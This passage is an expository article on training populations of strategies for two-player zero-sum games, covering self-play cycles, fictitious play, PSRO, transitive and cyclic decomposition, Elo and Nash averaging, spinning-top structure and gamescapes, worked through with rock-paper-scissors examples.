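# Measuring and maintaining diversity among learned strategies in two-player games

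## Why a learner may need many strategies instead of one

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess, poker or rock-paper-scissors, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Computer programs learn to play these games largely by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. This usually produces a single strategy, also called a "policy" or "agent". A strategy is one complete way of playing the game, often stored as the weights of a neural network. A single strategy is enough for some games, but in others every strategy loses to some other strategy, so researchers train a population, which is a set of strategies that the learning method keeps and can choose among. A population of near-copies is hardly better than one strategy, so much of the research concerns how to measure a population's diversity and maintain it during training.

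Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through by hand, and it has the circular structure that causes trouble in much larger games.

### Payoffs, mixtures and equilibrium

A payoff table records the average result of each row strategy against each column strategy. With 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, rock-paper-scissors looks like this:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
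| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The column player receives the negative of each entry. A game like StarCraft, a real-time war game, has too many possible strategies for anyone to write out the whole table, so researchers fill in entries only for the strategies they have. To fill in an entry, they have the two strategies play each other many times and average the results.

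A player can use a mixture instead of a single strategy. A mixture is a rule for choosing among strategies at random with fixed probabilities, such as rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against that mixture, rock averages 0 because its losses to paper cancel its wins over scissors. Paper averages ½ − ¼ = ¼, and scissors averages −½ + ¼ = −¼. Paper is therefore the best response, the strategy that scores highest against a given opponent or mixture.

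A Nash equilibrium is a pair of mixtures from which neither player gains by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each strategy with probability one third. Every strategy then has an average payoff of zero, so neither player gains by switching. The opponent can exploit any uneven mixture, as paper exploited the surplus of rock above. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has an equilibrium, provided the players may mix.

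Exploitability measures how far a pair of mixtures is from equilibrium. Write $A$ for the row player's payoff table, $p$ for the row player's mixture and $q$ for the column player's. Each player looks up how much a best response would add to their current score, and the exploitability is the average of the two gains:

$$\text{exploitability}(p,q)=\tfrac12\Big[\max_i\,(Aq)_i-\min_j\,(A^{\top}p)_j\Big].$$

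If both players always choose rock, each could gain 1 by switching to paper, so the exploitability is 1. If both use the half-rock mixture, it is ¼. If one player always chooses rock and the other mixes evenly, only the even mixer can gain by switching, so the exploitability is the average of 1 and 0, which is ½. At equilibrium, it is zero.

Papers define exploitability differently. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) averages over the players, as here, while the survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the sum, which is twice as large. The survey also warns that the exploitability reported for large games is only a lower bound, because nobody can compute an exact best response and experimenters train an approximate one instead. If that approximate response is weak, a strategy can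 look safer than it is.

### Self-play, and where it goes in circles

The simplest way to train a strategy without a teacher is self-play, in which the learner plays against its current self, finds an improvement, and then plays against the improved version. Suppose a learner in rock-paper-scissors starts with rock and always finds the best response.

| Generation | Strategy | Score against the previous generation | Score against the generation before that | Exploitability if both players use it |
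|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | – | – | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1 | – | 1 |
| 3 | Scissors | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | Rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Each generation beats the one before it by the largest margin the rules allow, but the fourth plays the same strategy as the first, and exploitability has not changed. A researcher who tracked only the win rate against the latest opponent would mistake this cycle for steady progress.

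The same procedure works well when strength is transitive. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) defines a game as transitive if every strategy $v$ has a rating $f(v)$ and the result of playing $v$ against $w$ is $f(v)-f(w)$. If a novice is rated 0, a club player 2 and a master 5, the club player beats the novice by 2 and the master beats the club player by 3, so the master beats the novice by 5. Improvements add up, so a strategy that beats the latest version also beats every earlier one.

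In a purely transitive game, the choice of opponent does not matter, because anything that raises a player's rating $f$ raises its score against everybody. Self-play is useful when the score depends on the rating difference through a curve that flattens at both ends. In the Elo system for chess ratings, for example, the probability that $v$ beats $w$ is $1/(1+e^{-\alpha(f(v)-f(w))})$ for some positive constant $\alpha$. With $\alpha=1$, a small improvement raises the chance of winning at a rate of 0.25 per rating point against an equal opponent. Against an opponent six points weaker, the rate is about 0.0025, which leaves a learner that follows the slope with almost no signal. Self-play keeps the slope steep by keeping the opponent level with the learner. Balduzzi and colleagues cite chess and Go among its successes.

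They expect cycles more often in games where players move at the same time or hide information from each other, such as poker and StarCraft. Few games are entirely cyclic or entirely free of cycles. Recent work still describes the problem. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) credits self-play with superhuman chess and Go, but also describes learners that forget how to handle earlier versions of themselves. *AgilePE* (2026), a study of drones that learn to chase and evade one another, lists cycling, forgetting and the collapse of one side among the known faults of naive self-play.

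Self-play still fits Balduzzi and colleagues' definition of open-ended learning. An ordinary learning algorithm optimises one fixed objective, such as its score against a given opponent. An open-ended one keeps generating new objectives, which in a game means new opponents to beat. By that definition the rock, paper, scissors, rock sequence is open-ended learning too, since the objective changed at every step. The difficulty is choosing a sequence of opponents so that beating each one improves the learner overall.

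### Keeping the old opponents

An obvious fix is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. Each player best-responds to the frequencies of all the opponent's past choices, treating them as a mixture. Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors open with rock and keep their current choice whenever two choices tie. They then play rock once, paper three times, scissors six times, rock nine times, paper twelve times, and so on in ever longer runs. The moves still cycle, but the overall frequency of each move approaches one third. If both players adopted these frequencies as their mixture, the exploitability would be 0.3 after 10 rounds, about 0.074 after 136 and about 0.035 after 571.

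Julia Robinson proved in the same year that this convergence happens in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Her proof guaranteed only a very slow rate, but in 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the gap shrinks like $t^{-1/2}$ after $t$ rounds. The run above fits this rate, since four times as many rounds roughly halve the exploitability. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, refuted the conjecture with a ten-strategy game that converges no faster than $t^{-1/3}$, even though no ties occur after the opening move. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, built a family of such games by starting from rock-paper-scissors and enlarging it step by step. For every whole number $k\ge 2$, they give a game with $(k+1)^2-5$ strategies in which the gap shrinks like $t^{-1/k}$. With 20 strategies,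 halving the gap takes about 16 times as many rounds, and with 76 strategies about 256 times as many, so a learner that remembers every opponent can still improve too slowly to be useful.

Berger points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that the modern version of fictitious play differs from Brown's in the order in which players update their beliefs. The lecture notes *Approximating the Solution*, which have the players choose in turn, describe the simultaneous version as slower. The notes also warn against choosing moves this way against a live opponent, because an opponent who knows the rule can predict each one. Fictitious play is a way of computing a mixture, which the player then uses in the actual game.

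Double oracle instead stores each strategy once and computes how often to use it. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) considers a robot that must cross a building where an adversary chooses where to hide sensors. There are far too many possible paths to list, but it is easy to find the best path against a known mixture of sensor placements. Double oracle therefore keeps a short list of paths and a short list of placements, solves the small game between them, and adds each side's best response from the full game. It repeats this until neither side has anything new to add. At that point neither player can do better by switching to any other path or placement, so the small game's solution is also an equilibrium of the full game. The process must end, because in the worst case the lists grow to include every path and placement.

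In practice the lists stayed short. On one map with 328 sensor placements, double oracle took 8.4 seconds and 47 rounds, while a standard solver working on the whole problem took 104.2 seconds.

Researchers who evolve competing populations had meanwhile run into the same cycles and forgetting. Bighashdel and colleagues recount that these researchers built archives of old strategies. One archive, the 2003 "Nash memory", also searched for equilibria among the strategies found so far.

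### The PSRO loop

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, combined these ideas under the name policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. An "oracle" here is any procedure that returns a good response to a given opponent. The loop runs as follows:

1. Begin with a small population for each player, often a single strategy that moves at random.
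2. Play the known strategies against each other and fill in the payoff table.
3. Compute a mixture for each player from that table. Standard choices include the table's Nash equilibrium.
4. For each player, train a new strategy against the other player's mixture, drawing one opponent from it for each practice game.
5. Add the new strategies to the populations and return to step 2. Stop when no response gains anything, or when the computing budget runs out.

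Because the opponents do not change during step 4, the learner trains in a fixed environment and can use any reinforcement learning method. PSRO works with estimated payoffs, approximate responses and any rule for choosing the mixture, whereas double oracle required exact payoffs, exact best responses and a Nash equilibrium in step 3.

Rock-paper-scissors is symmetric, so both players can share one population. Starting from rock alone, the payoff table grows twice:

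$$
\begin{pmatrix}0\end{pmatrix}
\;\longrightarrow\;
\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}
\;\longrightarrow\;
\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&1\\1&0&-1\\-1&1&0\end{pmatrix}
$$

| Population | Equilibrium of the table | Best response in the full game | Its score | Exploitability of the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock always | Paper | 1 | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Paper always | Scissors | 1 | 1 |
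| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | None gains | 0 | 0 |

Up to this point, PSRO has found the same strategies as self-play, in the same order. At the next step, self-play responds to scissors alone and returns to rock, while PSRO responds to the mixture of all three. No strategy scores above zero against that mixture, so PSRO stops.

In the middle row, adding paper did not reduce the exploitability of the equilibrium. With only rock and paper in the population, there is no reason to play rock, so the equilibrium is to play only paper, which always loses to scissors. If both players had used one third rock and two thirds paper, scissors could have gained only ⅓. The equilibrium understates the value of having both strategies because it is calculated from a table that leaves out scissors.

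Lanctot and colleagues show that the older methods are special cases that differ only in the mixture chosen at step 3. Putting all the weight on the newest strategy gives the circular sequence of best responses. Equal weight on every stored strategy gives fictitious play, and the Nash equilibrium gives double oracle. The choice of mixture affects diversity. Against an equal mix of rock and paper, paper averages ½, scissors 0 and rock −½, so the best response is paper again and the population gains a duplicate. Fictitious play relies on these duplicates because it can give a strategy more weight only by repeating it. If each one takes days to train, storing the weight as a number would be much faster.

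Training a new response against the equilibrium mixture avoids that waste, but a strategy with zero weight in the mixture never appears as a practice opponent, so the new response may play badly against it. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every stored strategy a minimum probability.

How many strategies PSRO can leave out depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors it can't leave out any, because the only equilibrium uses all three. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any rule that computes the mixture from the current payoff table alone, and for any number $N$, there is a game with $N$ strategies in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or must add every strategy first. In practice, PSRO has done much better than this worst case. Bighashdel and colleagues credit algorithms inspired by PSRO with beating human experts at StarCraft.

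### What diversity is for

*Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) gives three reasons why the stored strategies should differ.

One reason a learner may need many strategies is to evaluate each one fairly. In rock-paper-scissors, paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so no single opponent can establish how good it is. A panel of opponents helps only if its members are different. If a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, all three strategies average zero against a panel of one rock, one paper and one scissors. If a second rock replaces the paper on the panel, paper's average rises to ⅓ and scissors' falls to −⅔, even though neither strategy has changed.

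Another reason is resistance to exploitation. A player who has only rock can lose every game to an opponent who notices. With rock and paper, the right mixture limits the average loss to ⅓, and with all three strategies it limits the loss to zero. This is the most solid of the arguments, but it only supports having the strategies that an equilibrium needs, not variety beyond them. In a transitive game, a learner needs no variety to avoid exploitation, because the strongest strategy is enough.

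The remaining reason is that varied opponents expose weaknesses that training can then correct. A learner that practises against half rock and half paper will settle on paper, and it never loses a point to scissors because it never meets it. Adding scissors to the practice mixture lowers paper's score, so training can respond to the weakness. Liu and colleagues add that a strategy trained against varied opponents can adapt to new ones after very few games. That claim depends on how neural networks generalise from one opponent to another, so it has to be tested by experiment, whereas the arithmetic of the table supports the points about evaluation and exploitation.

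### Finding an equilibrium, or learning all the ways to play

Zhang and colleagues see the main goal of PSRO as finding a small population whose mixtures approximate an equilibrium of the full game, so they measure a population by the lowest exploitability that any mixture of it can reach. Balduzzi and colleagues have a broader goal. They want a population that covers the strategic dimensions of a game and plays each of them well, so that a player using it can fully exploit a weak opponent and also tie with a strong one.

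In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose among the three moves with equal probability, which averages zero points per game against any opponent. Against an opponent who always plays rock, paper would win one point per game. A learner whose population of strategies includes paper can win that point, but only by departing from the equilibrium and risking a loss if it is wrong about the opponent.

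Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which a learner reaches an equilibrium without learning a diverse set of strategies. If any game is given an extra move that always forces a tie, playing that move every time is an equilibrium. When PSRO starts from that move in rock-paper-scissors, the best response to it scores zero, so the loop stops at once with an exploitability of zero and a population that contains only the tying move.

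The same thing happens in a less artificial case, when a population holds weak versions of rock, paper and scissors, each of which wins its good match-up only slightly more often than it loses. An even mix of them may already be an equilibrium of the full game, and a training loop that responds only to that equilibrium would then find no improvement. In that case, adding a more reliable version of paper would not reduce exploitability, which is already zero. Training it is unnecessary if the goal is only to find an equilibrium, but it may be the most valuable missing strategy for a learner that expects to meet opponents that overuse rock.

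## Testing how cyclic a game is

Whether a learner needs a population depends on how much a game resembles rock-paper-scissors rather than a plain contest of strength. Most games mix the two, and researchers estimate the proportions from matches between strategies they already have.

### From match results to a payoff table

A set of $n$ strategies has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and each pair has to play enough matches for a usable average. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of three simulated drones and ran 500 matches for each pair of strategies. At that rate, ten strategies would require 22,500 matches across 45 pairs. Where one side has an advantage, as White does in chess, the two strategies should play each side equally often, or the average will partly reflect that advantage.

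The experimenter then makes the win rates antisymmetric, so that the entry for A against B is minus the entry for B against A. Balduzzi and colleagues give two ways to do this. The first is to subtract one half from the win probability $p$, counting a draw as half a win. Doubling the result gives the scale of the rock-paper-scissors table, where 1 is a certain win and −1 is a certain loss. The second is to take the log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

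| Win rate | Minus one half | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 0.49 | 4.60 |

The two forms differ most for lopsided pairs. Raising the win rate from 90 to 99 percent hardly changes the first form but more than doubles the log odds. Log odds also become infinite when one strategy wins every match, so the experimenter has to cap them or add an imaginary win to each side. With the added wins, a 500–0 record becomes 501–1, which gives log odds of 6.2.

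### Splitting the table in two

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every antisymmetric game is the sum of a transitive game, in which each result is a difference between two ratings, and a cyclic game, in which every strategy's wins and losses average out to zero. For a table $A$ with $n$ strategies, the calculation takes three steps:

$$r_i=\frac1n\sum_j A_{ij},\qquad T_{ij}=r_i-r_j,\qquad C_{ij}=A_{ij}-T_{ij}.$$

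The rating $r_i$ is the average of row $i$ of $A$, $T$ is the transitive part and $C$ is the remainder. $C$ is cyclic because each of its rows averages zero. Every win in the table is also another strategy's loss, so the ratings average zero. Row $i$ of $T$ therefore averages $r_i$, the same as row $i$ of $A$, and the difference between the two rows averages zero. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) applies the same split to people's preferences between language-model answers and includes a proof that no other split meets both conditions.

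The four-strategy game RPS-X can be separated into a cyclic part and a transitive part. Rock, paper and scissors beat one another in the usual cycle with payoffs of 1, and X beats each of them with a payoff of 2/5.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | X | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
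| **X** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |

Rock, paper and scissors have the same rating, so the transitive part contains only X's lead of 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4 over each of them. Subtracting it leaves pure rock-paper-scissors, with zeros in X's row and column. The squared entries of the two parts always add up to the same total as the squared entries of the whole table, so we can measure each part by its share of that total. Here the cyclic part contributes 6 and the transitive part 6 × 0.16 = 0.96, so the game is about 86 percent cyclic.

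Even so, the equilibrium of RPS-X is a single strategy, since X beats everything else. The cyclic share is a better guide to how hard X is to find. A self-play learner that starts with rock moves to paper, because paper scores 1 against rock and X scores only 0.4. It then moves to scissors and back to rock, never trying X. PSRO collects rock, paper and scissors, then trains against an even mixture of them. X scores 0.4 against that mixture and the other three score 0, so PSRO adds X and stops. A method that keeps a population can still miss X if it trains each strategy only against opponents that strategy already beats.

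If the circle's payoffs were below 0.4 instead of 1, X would be the best response to everything, and self-play would find it immediately. The transitive part also rises above half of the squared payoffs when the circle's payoffs drop below 0.4. That the two thresholds coincide is a feature of this particular game, and there is no general percentage at which self-play begins to fail.

The percentage also depends on whether the table contains log odds or win rates. Suppose three players follow the Elo formula exactly, with each one 2 log-odds units stronger than the next. The win rates are 88 percent between neighbours and 98 percent between the first and the last. A table of log odds has entries of 2, 2 and 4, and its cyclic part is zero. A table of win rates minus one half has entries of 0.38, 0.38 and 0.48. The first two no longer sum to the third, because no win rate can exceed 100 percent.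 About 5 percent of the squared payoffs are therefore counted as cyclic, even though the stronger player is the favourite in every pairing.

Duplicate strategies also change the result. Adding a second scissors to rock-paper-scissors gives rock another opponent it beats and paper another it loses to, so their row averages become ¼ and −¼. The game then appears to be 10 percent transitive, even though the duplicate adds no new way to play.

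Missing strategies distort the measurement more than either. A table with only two strategies is always purely transitive, since one number describes it. Rock and paper alone therefore look like a weak player and a strong one, and adding scissors raises the cyclic share from zero to 100 percent. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that a strategy that seems worthless may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has found yet. A large cyclic share in carefully measured results is good evidence of cycles in the game, but a small one may only mean that the strategies in the table are too alike.

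### What an Elo rating leaves out

An Elo rating compresses a player's whole row into one number. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, work out when this loses nothing. The Elo formula makes the log odds of a win proportional to the difference between two ratings, so Elo can reproduce a table exactly when the log-odds form has no cyclic part. Equivalently, if $A$ is the log-odds table, its entries around any triangle of players $i$, $j$ and $k$ must cancel:

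$$A_{ij}+A_{jk}+A_{ki}=0.$$

When the condition fails, the ratings settle where each player's predicted number of wins equals the actual number, but predictions for individual pairings can be badly wrong. In RPS-X, a payoff of 0.4 corresponds to a 70 percent win rate, and X ends up about 147 Elo points above the others. The resulting predictions are correct for all of X's matches, but they give rock a 50 percent chance against paper, even though paper always wins.

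The same thing happened with real Go programs. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* uses published results for seven variants of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat top professionals, and an older program called Zen. Three of the eight formed a cycle. In the table below, "value" is an AlphaGo variant that used a network to judge positions, and "policy" is one that used a network to propose moves.

| Pairing | Actual win rate of the first | Elo forecast | Forecast with two extra coordinates |
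|---|---|---|---|
| Value against policy | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The last column comes from an extension that gives each player two coordinates $(a,b)$ as well as a rating and adds $a_ib_j-b_ia_j$ to the rating difference. This term can represent a cycle. If rock, scissors and paper are spaced evenly around the origin, each gets a positive term against the next and a negative one against the previous. Across all eight programs, the extension cut the overall error (the square root of the summed squared differences) from 0.85 to 0.35. Some improvement was expected from fitting three numbers per player instead of one, but the extension also corrects the favourites, which a trainer would need when choosing opponents.

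### Averaging against an equilibrium

Elo ratings, like plain averages, depend on the choice of opponents. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* proposes Nash averaging as a remedy. The method treats the payoff table as a game, finds its equilibrium mixture, and scores each strategy by its average result against that mixture.

A table can have several equilibria, so the method uses the one with maximum entropy, which spreads its weight as evenly as possible. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) proves that this equilibrium is unique. Any blend of two equilibria of a zero-sum game is also an equilibrium, so if two different equilibria tied for the highest entropy, a blend of them would be an equilibrium with even higher entropy.

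Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99 percent of the time, so that each matchup's entry in the table is 4.6 or −4.6 in log odds. Each strategy's plain average is then zero. Adding a second copy of C changes the plain averages to −1.15 for A and 1.15 for B, so B appears to be the best. The maximum-entropy equilibrium gives A and B a third each and splits the remaining third between the two copies of C, which keeps every strategy's Nash average at zero.

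In RPS-X, the equilibrium puts all its weight on X. X has a Nash average of 0, and the other strategies each have −0.4. No strategy can have a positive Nash average, because if one beat the mixture, the mixture would not be an equilibrium.

In the volleyball experiment by Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, the final training stage improved tactics and flying skills together and produced a team that won 71.5 percent of its matches against the team from the stage before. In a game with cycles, that might only mean that the new team was a good counter to the old one. The researchers therefore drew ten strategies at random from all their training runs and computed the equilibrium of the ten-by-ten table. It gave three strategies weights of 0.37, 0.07 and 0.56 and left out the other seven. Against this mixture, the earlier team won 31.4 percent of its matches and the later one 47.6 percent. The later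 team had therefore improved against more than just its predecessor, though it still won slightly less than half its matches against a mixture of only three strategies.

The equilibrium used in Nash averaging can change abruptly when the payoffs barely change. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* adds a growing transitive advantage to a three-strategy cycle, and at one threshold the equilibrium switches from an equal mix of the first and third strategies to the first alone. Since the payoffs are estimated from matches, chance results can move a table across such a threshold. Nash averaging also ignores any strategy outside the equilibrium, so it doesn't help a learner who expects to meet weak opponents. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that Nash averaging is a rediscovery of an older voting rule, maximal lotteries, and that earlier extensions to games with more than two players can be affected by adding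 copies of a strategy. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) estimates a separate payoff table, with its own equilibrium, for each context in which the agents compete, instead of a single table for all of them.

### The spinning-top hypothesis

A single percentage for a whole game doesn't show at which skill levels the cycles occur. If they occur only among beginners, a learner may soon improve past them. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that most games people actually play resemble a spinning top when strategies are stacked by strength and the width at each level represents the amount of cycling there. The top is narrow at the bottom, where everyone plays terribly, wide in the middle, and narrow again near optimal play.

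Part of their case is a mathematical argument about games that last many moves. If the opening moves do not settle the result, two strategies can use them as a code to identify themselves, and one can then lose on purpose. With $n$ yes-or-no signals, a designer can distinguish $2^n$ strategies and choose freely which loses to which, including arranging them in one enormous cycle. These strategies are artificial, and they must be mediocre because they waste moves and throw games. The argument shows that huge cycles exist at middling strength, but whether a learner will run into them has to be tested by experiment.

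To measure the shape, Czarnecki and colleagues introduced Nash clustering, which peels a payoff table in layers:

1. Compute the maximum-entropy equilibrium of all the strategies.
2. Put every strategy that has positive weight in it into the first cluster.
3. Remove that cluster and compute the equilibrium of the strategies that remain.
4. Repeat until none are left.

Adding one hopeless strategy to RPS-X, a player who always resigns, produces a miniature spinning top:

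| Round | Strategies remaining | Equilibrium | Cluster size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, rock, paper, scissors, resigner | X always | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper, scissors, resigner | One third each of rock, paper and scissors | 3 |
| 3 | Resigner | Resigner always | 1 |

The size of a cluster measures how much cycling there is at that level. Each cluster does at least as well as any later one when both sides mix their strategies well, but a single strategy in a later cluster can still beat one in an earlier cluster. For example, a strategy added to rock-paper-scissors that beats rock by ½ and loses to paper and scissors by 1 each averages −½ against the even mixture of the original three, so it falls into a later cluster than rock despite beating it.

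Czarnecki and colleagues found the shape in small board games, including versions of tic-tac-toe, Hex and Go, and among the StarCraft II agents from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar. The exceptions include Colonel Blotto (in which players divide troops among battlefields), the disc game (an artificial game built to be purely cyclic) and Kuhn poker (a three-card version of poker). Each of these games ends after at most a few decisions, which leaves little room for the coded openings that the mathematical argument relies on.

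No experiment can include every strategy, so the measured shape of a game depends partly on how researchers choose a sample. For the board games, Czarnecki and colleagues ran standard search programs and varied their strength by changing how many moves ahead they looked or how many games they simulated before moving. This covers a wide range of skill, but the players at each level are all variants of the same few programs. The StarCraft sample has a different bias because it contains only the strategies that the training run produced. AlphaStar's training included agents whose job was to exploit others, which would add cycles that ordinary players might never meet.

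### Evidence from human players

Human games avoid that particular bias. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, collected more than a billion records from the websites Lichess and FICS, and sampled 120,000 Lichess games from each month. Individual players meet too rarely to fill a table of results, so the researchers grouped players by rating and treated each group as a single strategy. They averaged results with White and Black, ran Nash clustering, and counted the three-step cycles passing through each group. The count uses a matrix $B$ with 1 wherever the row group beats the column group and 0 elsewhere. The diagonal of $B^3$ gives the number of cycles through each group.

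Both measures peaked at ratings between 1300 and 1700 in every year from 2013 to 2020, on both sites. Most players have ratings in this range. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that people get stuck there because each style has so many counters.

The researchers' method could show more cycles in the middle ratings even if the game had none. When two rating groups had never played each other, the researchers filled in the result with the Elo forecast, which cannot contain a cycle. These gaps are most likely at the highest and lowest ratings, where there are few players. In the middle, where there are many, the entries come from real games, and neighbouring groups are so evenly matched that chance can reverse the apparent winner. For example, a 10-point rating lead gives an expected score of 51.4 percent. Grouping by rating also hides any cycle among players of equal rating, such as three opening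 styles that beat one another in a circle, so the game could be more or less cyclic than measured.

*JiangJun* (2023) repeated the analysis on records of real xiangqi (Chinese chess) games and also found a spinning-top structure. It used the same two measures, Nash clusters and three-step cycles, so its result is weaker supporting evidence than the same finding from a different method would be.

### When self-play is enough

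If the spinning top model is right, it also indicates how large a population should be. Suppose strategies fall into strict layers, each of which beats everything below it, and a population contains a complete layer. Any new strategy that beats the whole population must then come from a higher layer, so the learner cannot cycle. The population needs as many strategies as the widest layer contains, but near the top, where layers are narrow, a few are enough.

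Sanjaya and colleagues tried this on their chess tables. They started with a fixed number of the weakest rating groups and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with a group that beat the current population on average. Populations of 50 or more reached the highest ratings in every table, and the Nash clusters were never much larger than 50. They conclude that training chess programs requires large, diverse populations. But chess is one of the best-known successes of self-play. The conflict comes largely from the rule for choosing replacements. Sanjaya and colleagues always chose the weakest group that would improve the population, so it moved slowly through the widest part of the spinning top. A good learning algorithm takes larger steps and may pass through that part without meeting most of its cycles. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer of *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) had similar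 doubts about the paper's practical value, praising its new perspective but calling it borderline and finding it hard to predict whether the proposed follow-up work would be fruitful.

A more direct check is to follow the learner's best responses. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, study players who take turns best-responding in games with random payoffs. With finitely many strategies, play must eventually loop, and the number and length of the loops depend heavily on the structure of the game. RPS-X has two loops. One runs through rock, paper and scissors, and the other consists of X responding to itself. Self-play works in this game only if it starts at X, because best responses from the other strategies never lead there.

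This suggests running a small trial before training a population. A developer can run self-play several times from different starting points, save strategies along the way, and play all of them against each other, not just each against its predecessor. If later strategies beat earlier ones across all the runs, and the top Nash clusters contain one or two strategies, self-play is probably enough. If late strategies lose to early ones, or the winners of separate runs beat one another in a circle, a population is likely to be worth the extra computation. The computation rises quickly with the size of the population. At 500 matches per pair, a table for 50 strategies takes 612,500 matches, on top of the training of each strategy.

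A program meant to exploit weak opponents needs varied strategies in any case. A program that only has to be hard to beat may need the population during training but not afterwards. In RPS-X, a learner has to keep rock, paper and scissors in its population at the same time to discover X, and can then discard all three.

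## Drawing the gamescape of a population

The transitive and cyclic shares reduce a payoff table to a single percentage. A drawing keeps more of the table because each strategy has its own point, and the points' positions show which strategies beat which others.

Each row of a payoff table gives the coordinates of a point, with one axis for each opponent. The gamescape is the set of all weighted averages of these points. Averaging rows has the same effect as mixing strategies. For example, a player who chooses rock half the time and paper half the time scores the average of the two rows. The gamescape therefore contains every set of results that the population can produce against the opponents in the table. It is a convex polytope, which is a line segment, a polygon or a higher-dimensional solid with flat sides and no dents.

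### All possible strategies and the observed ones

Balduzzi and colleagues define two gamescapes. Each strategy $w$ in the set $W$ of all possible strategies has a record $\phi(w,\cdot)$ of its results against every possible opponent. The functional gamescape is the set of all mixtures of these records. The empirical gamescape contains only the mixtures of the rows in an actual payoff table.

In rock-paper-scissors, the functional and empirical gamescapes are the same once all three moves are in the table. In a larger game, nobody can compute the functional gamescape. If a strategy is a neural network, every setting of its weights is another strategy, so there are infinitely many records, each infinitely long. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) treats StarCraft and Go this way, with a payoff table that grows whenever training produces a new strategy.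 The empirical gamescape can be computed from the matches in that table alone.

### Rock-paper-scissors as a triangle

In the rock-paper-scissors table, rock has the row (0, −1, 1), paper has (1, 0, −1) and scissors has (−1, 1, 0). Plotted as points, each pair of rows is √6 ≈ 2.45 apart, so the gamescape is an equilateral triangle. Its corners are the three moves, and its edges are mixtures of two moves. Its centre, (0, 0, 0), is the even mixture of all three.

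Adding a second copy of scissors gives a larger table:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Scissors (copy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Scissors (copy)** | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The points now have four coordinates, but the last two rows are the same point, so the gamescape is still a triangle. Deleting the fourth coordinate gives back the original triangle, and copying the third coordinate restores the fourth. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that this works for any redundant strategy, one whose results match those of a mixture of the others. For example, a strategy that plays rock and paper equally often is a point halfway along an edge, so it adds no corner.

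The two triangles are equivalent but differ in size. Rock and paper are now √10 ≈ 3.16 apart, because the difference in their results against scissors counts twice, and each is √7 ≈ 2.65 from scissors. The area has grown from about 2.6 to about 3.4. A diversity score based on the area of the gamescape would therefore rise when someone copies a strategy, even though the population has gained no new strategy.

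### Why a transitive game gives a line

In the earlier example of a transitive game, a novice had a rating of 0, a club player 2 and a master 5, and each result was the difference between two ratings. The rows are (0, −2, −5), (2, 0, −3) and (5, 3, 0). Adding 2 to every entry of the novice's row gives the club player's row, and adding 5 gives the master's. The three points therefore lie on a straight line, as would the point for any other player with a rating.

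The club player is redundant here, because someone who plays like the novice 60 percent of the time and like the master 40 percent gets exactly the club player's results. However many players there are, only the weakest and the strongest are corners of the gamescape.

### The disc game

In the disc game, each strategy is a point in a flat disc. The payoff of $v$ against $w$ is the same term that the extended Elo ratings use for cycles:

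$$\phi(v,w)=v_1w_2-v_2w_1=|v|\,|w|\sin\theta,$$

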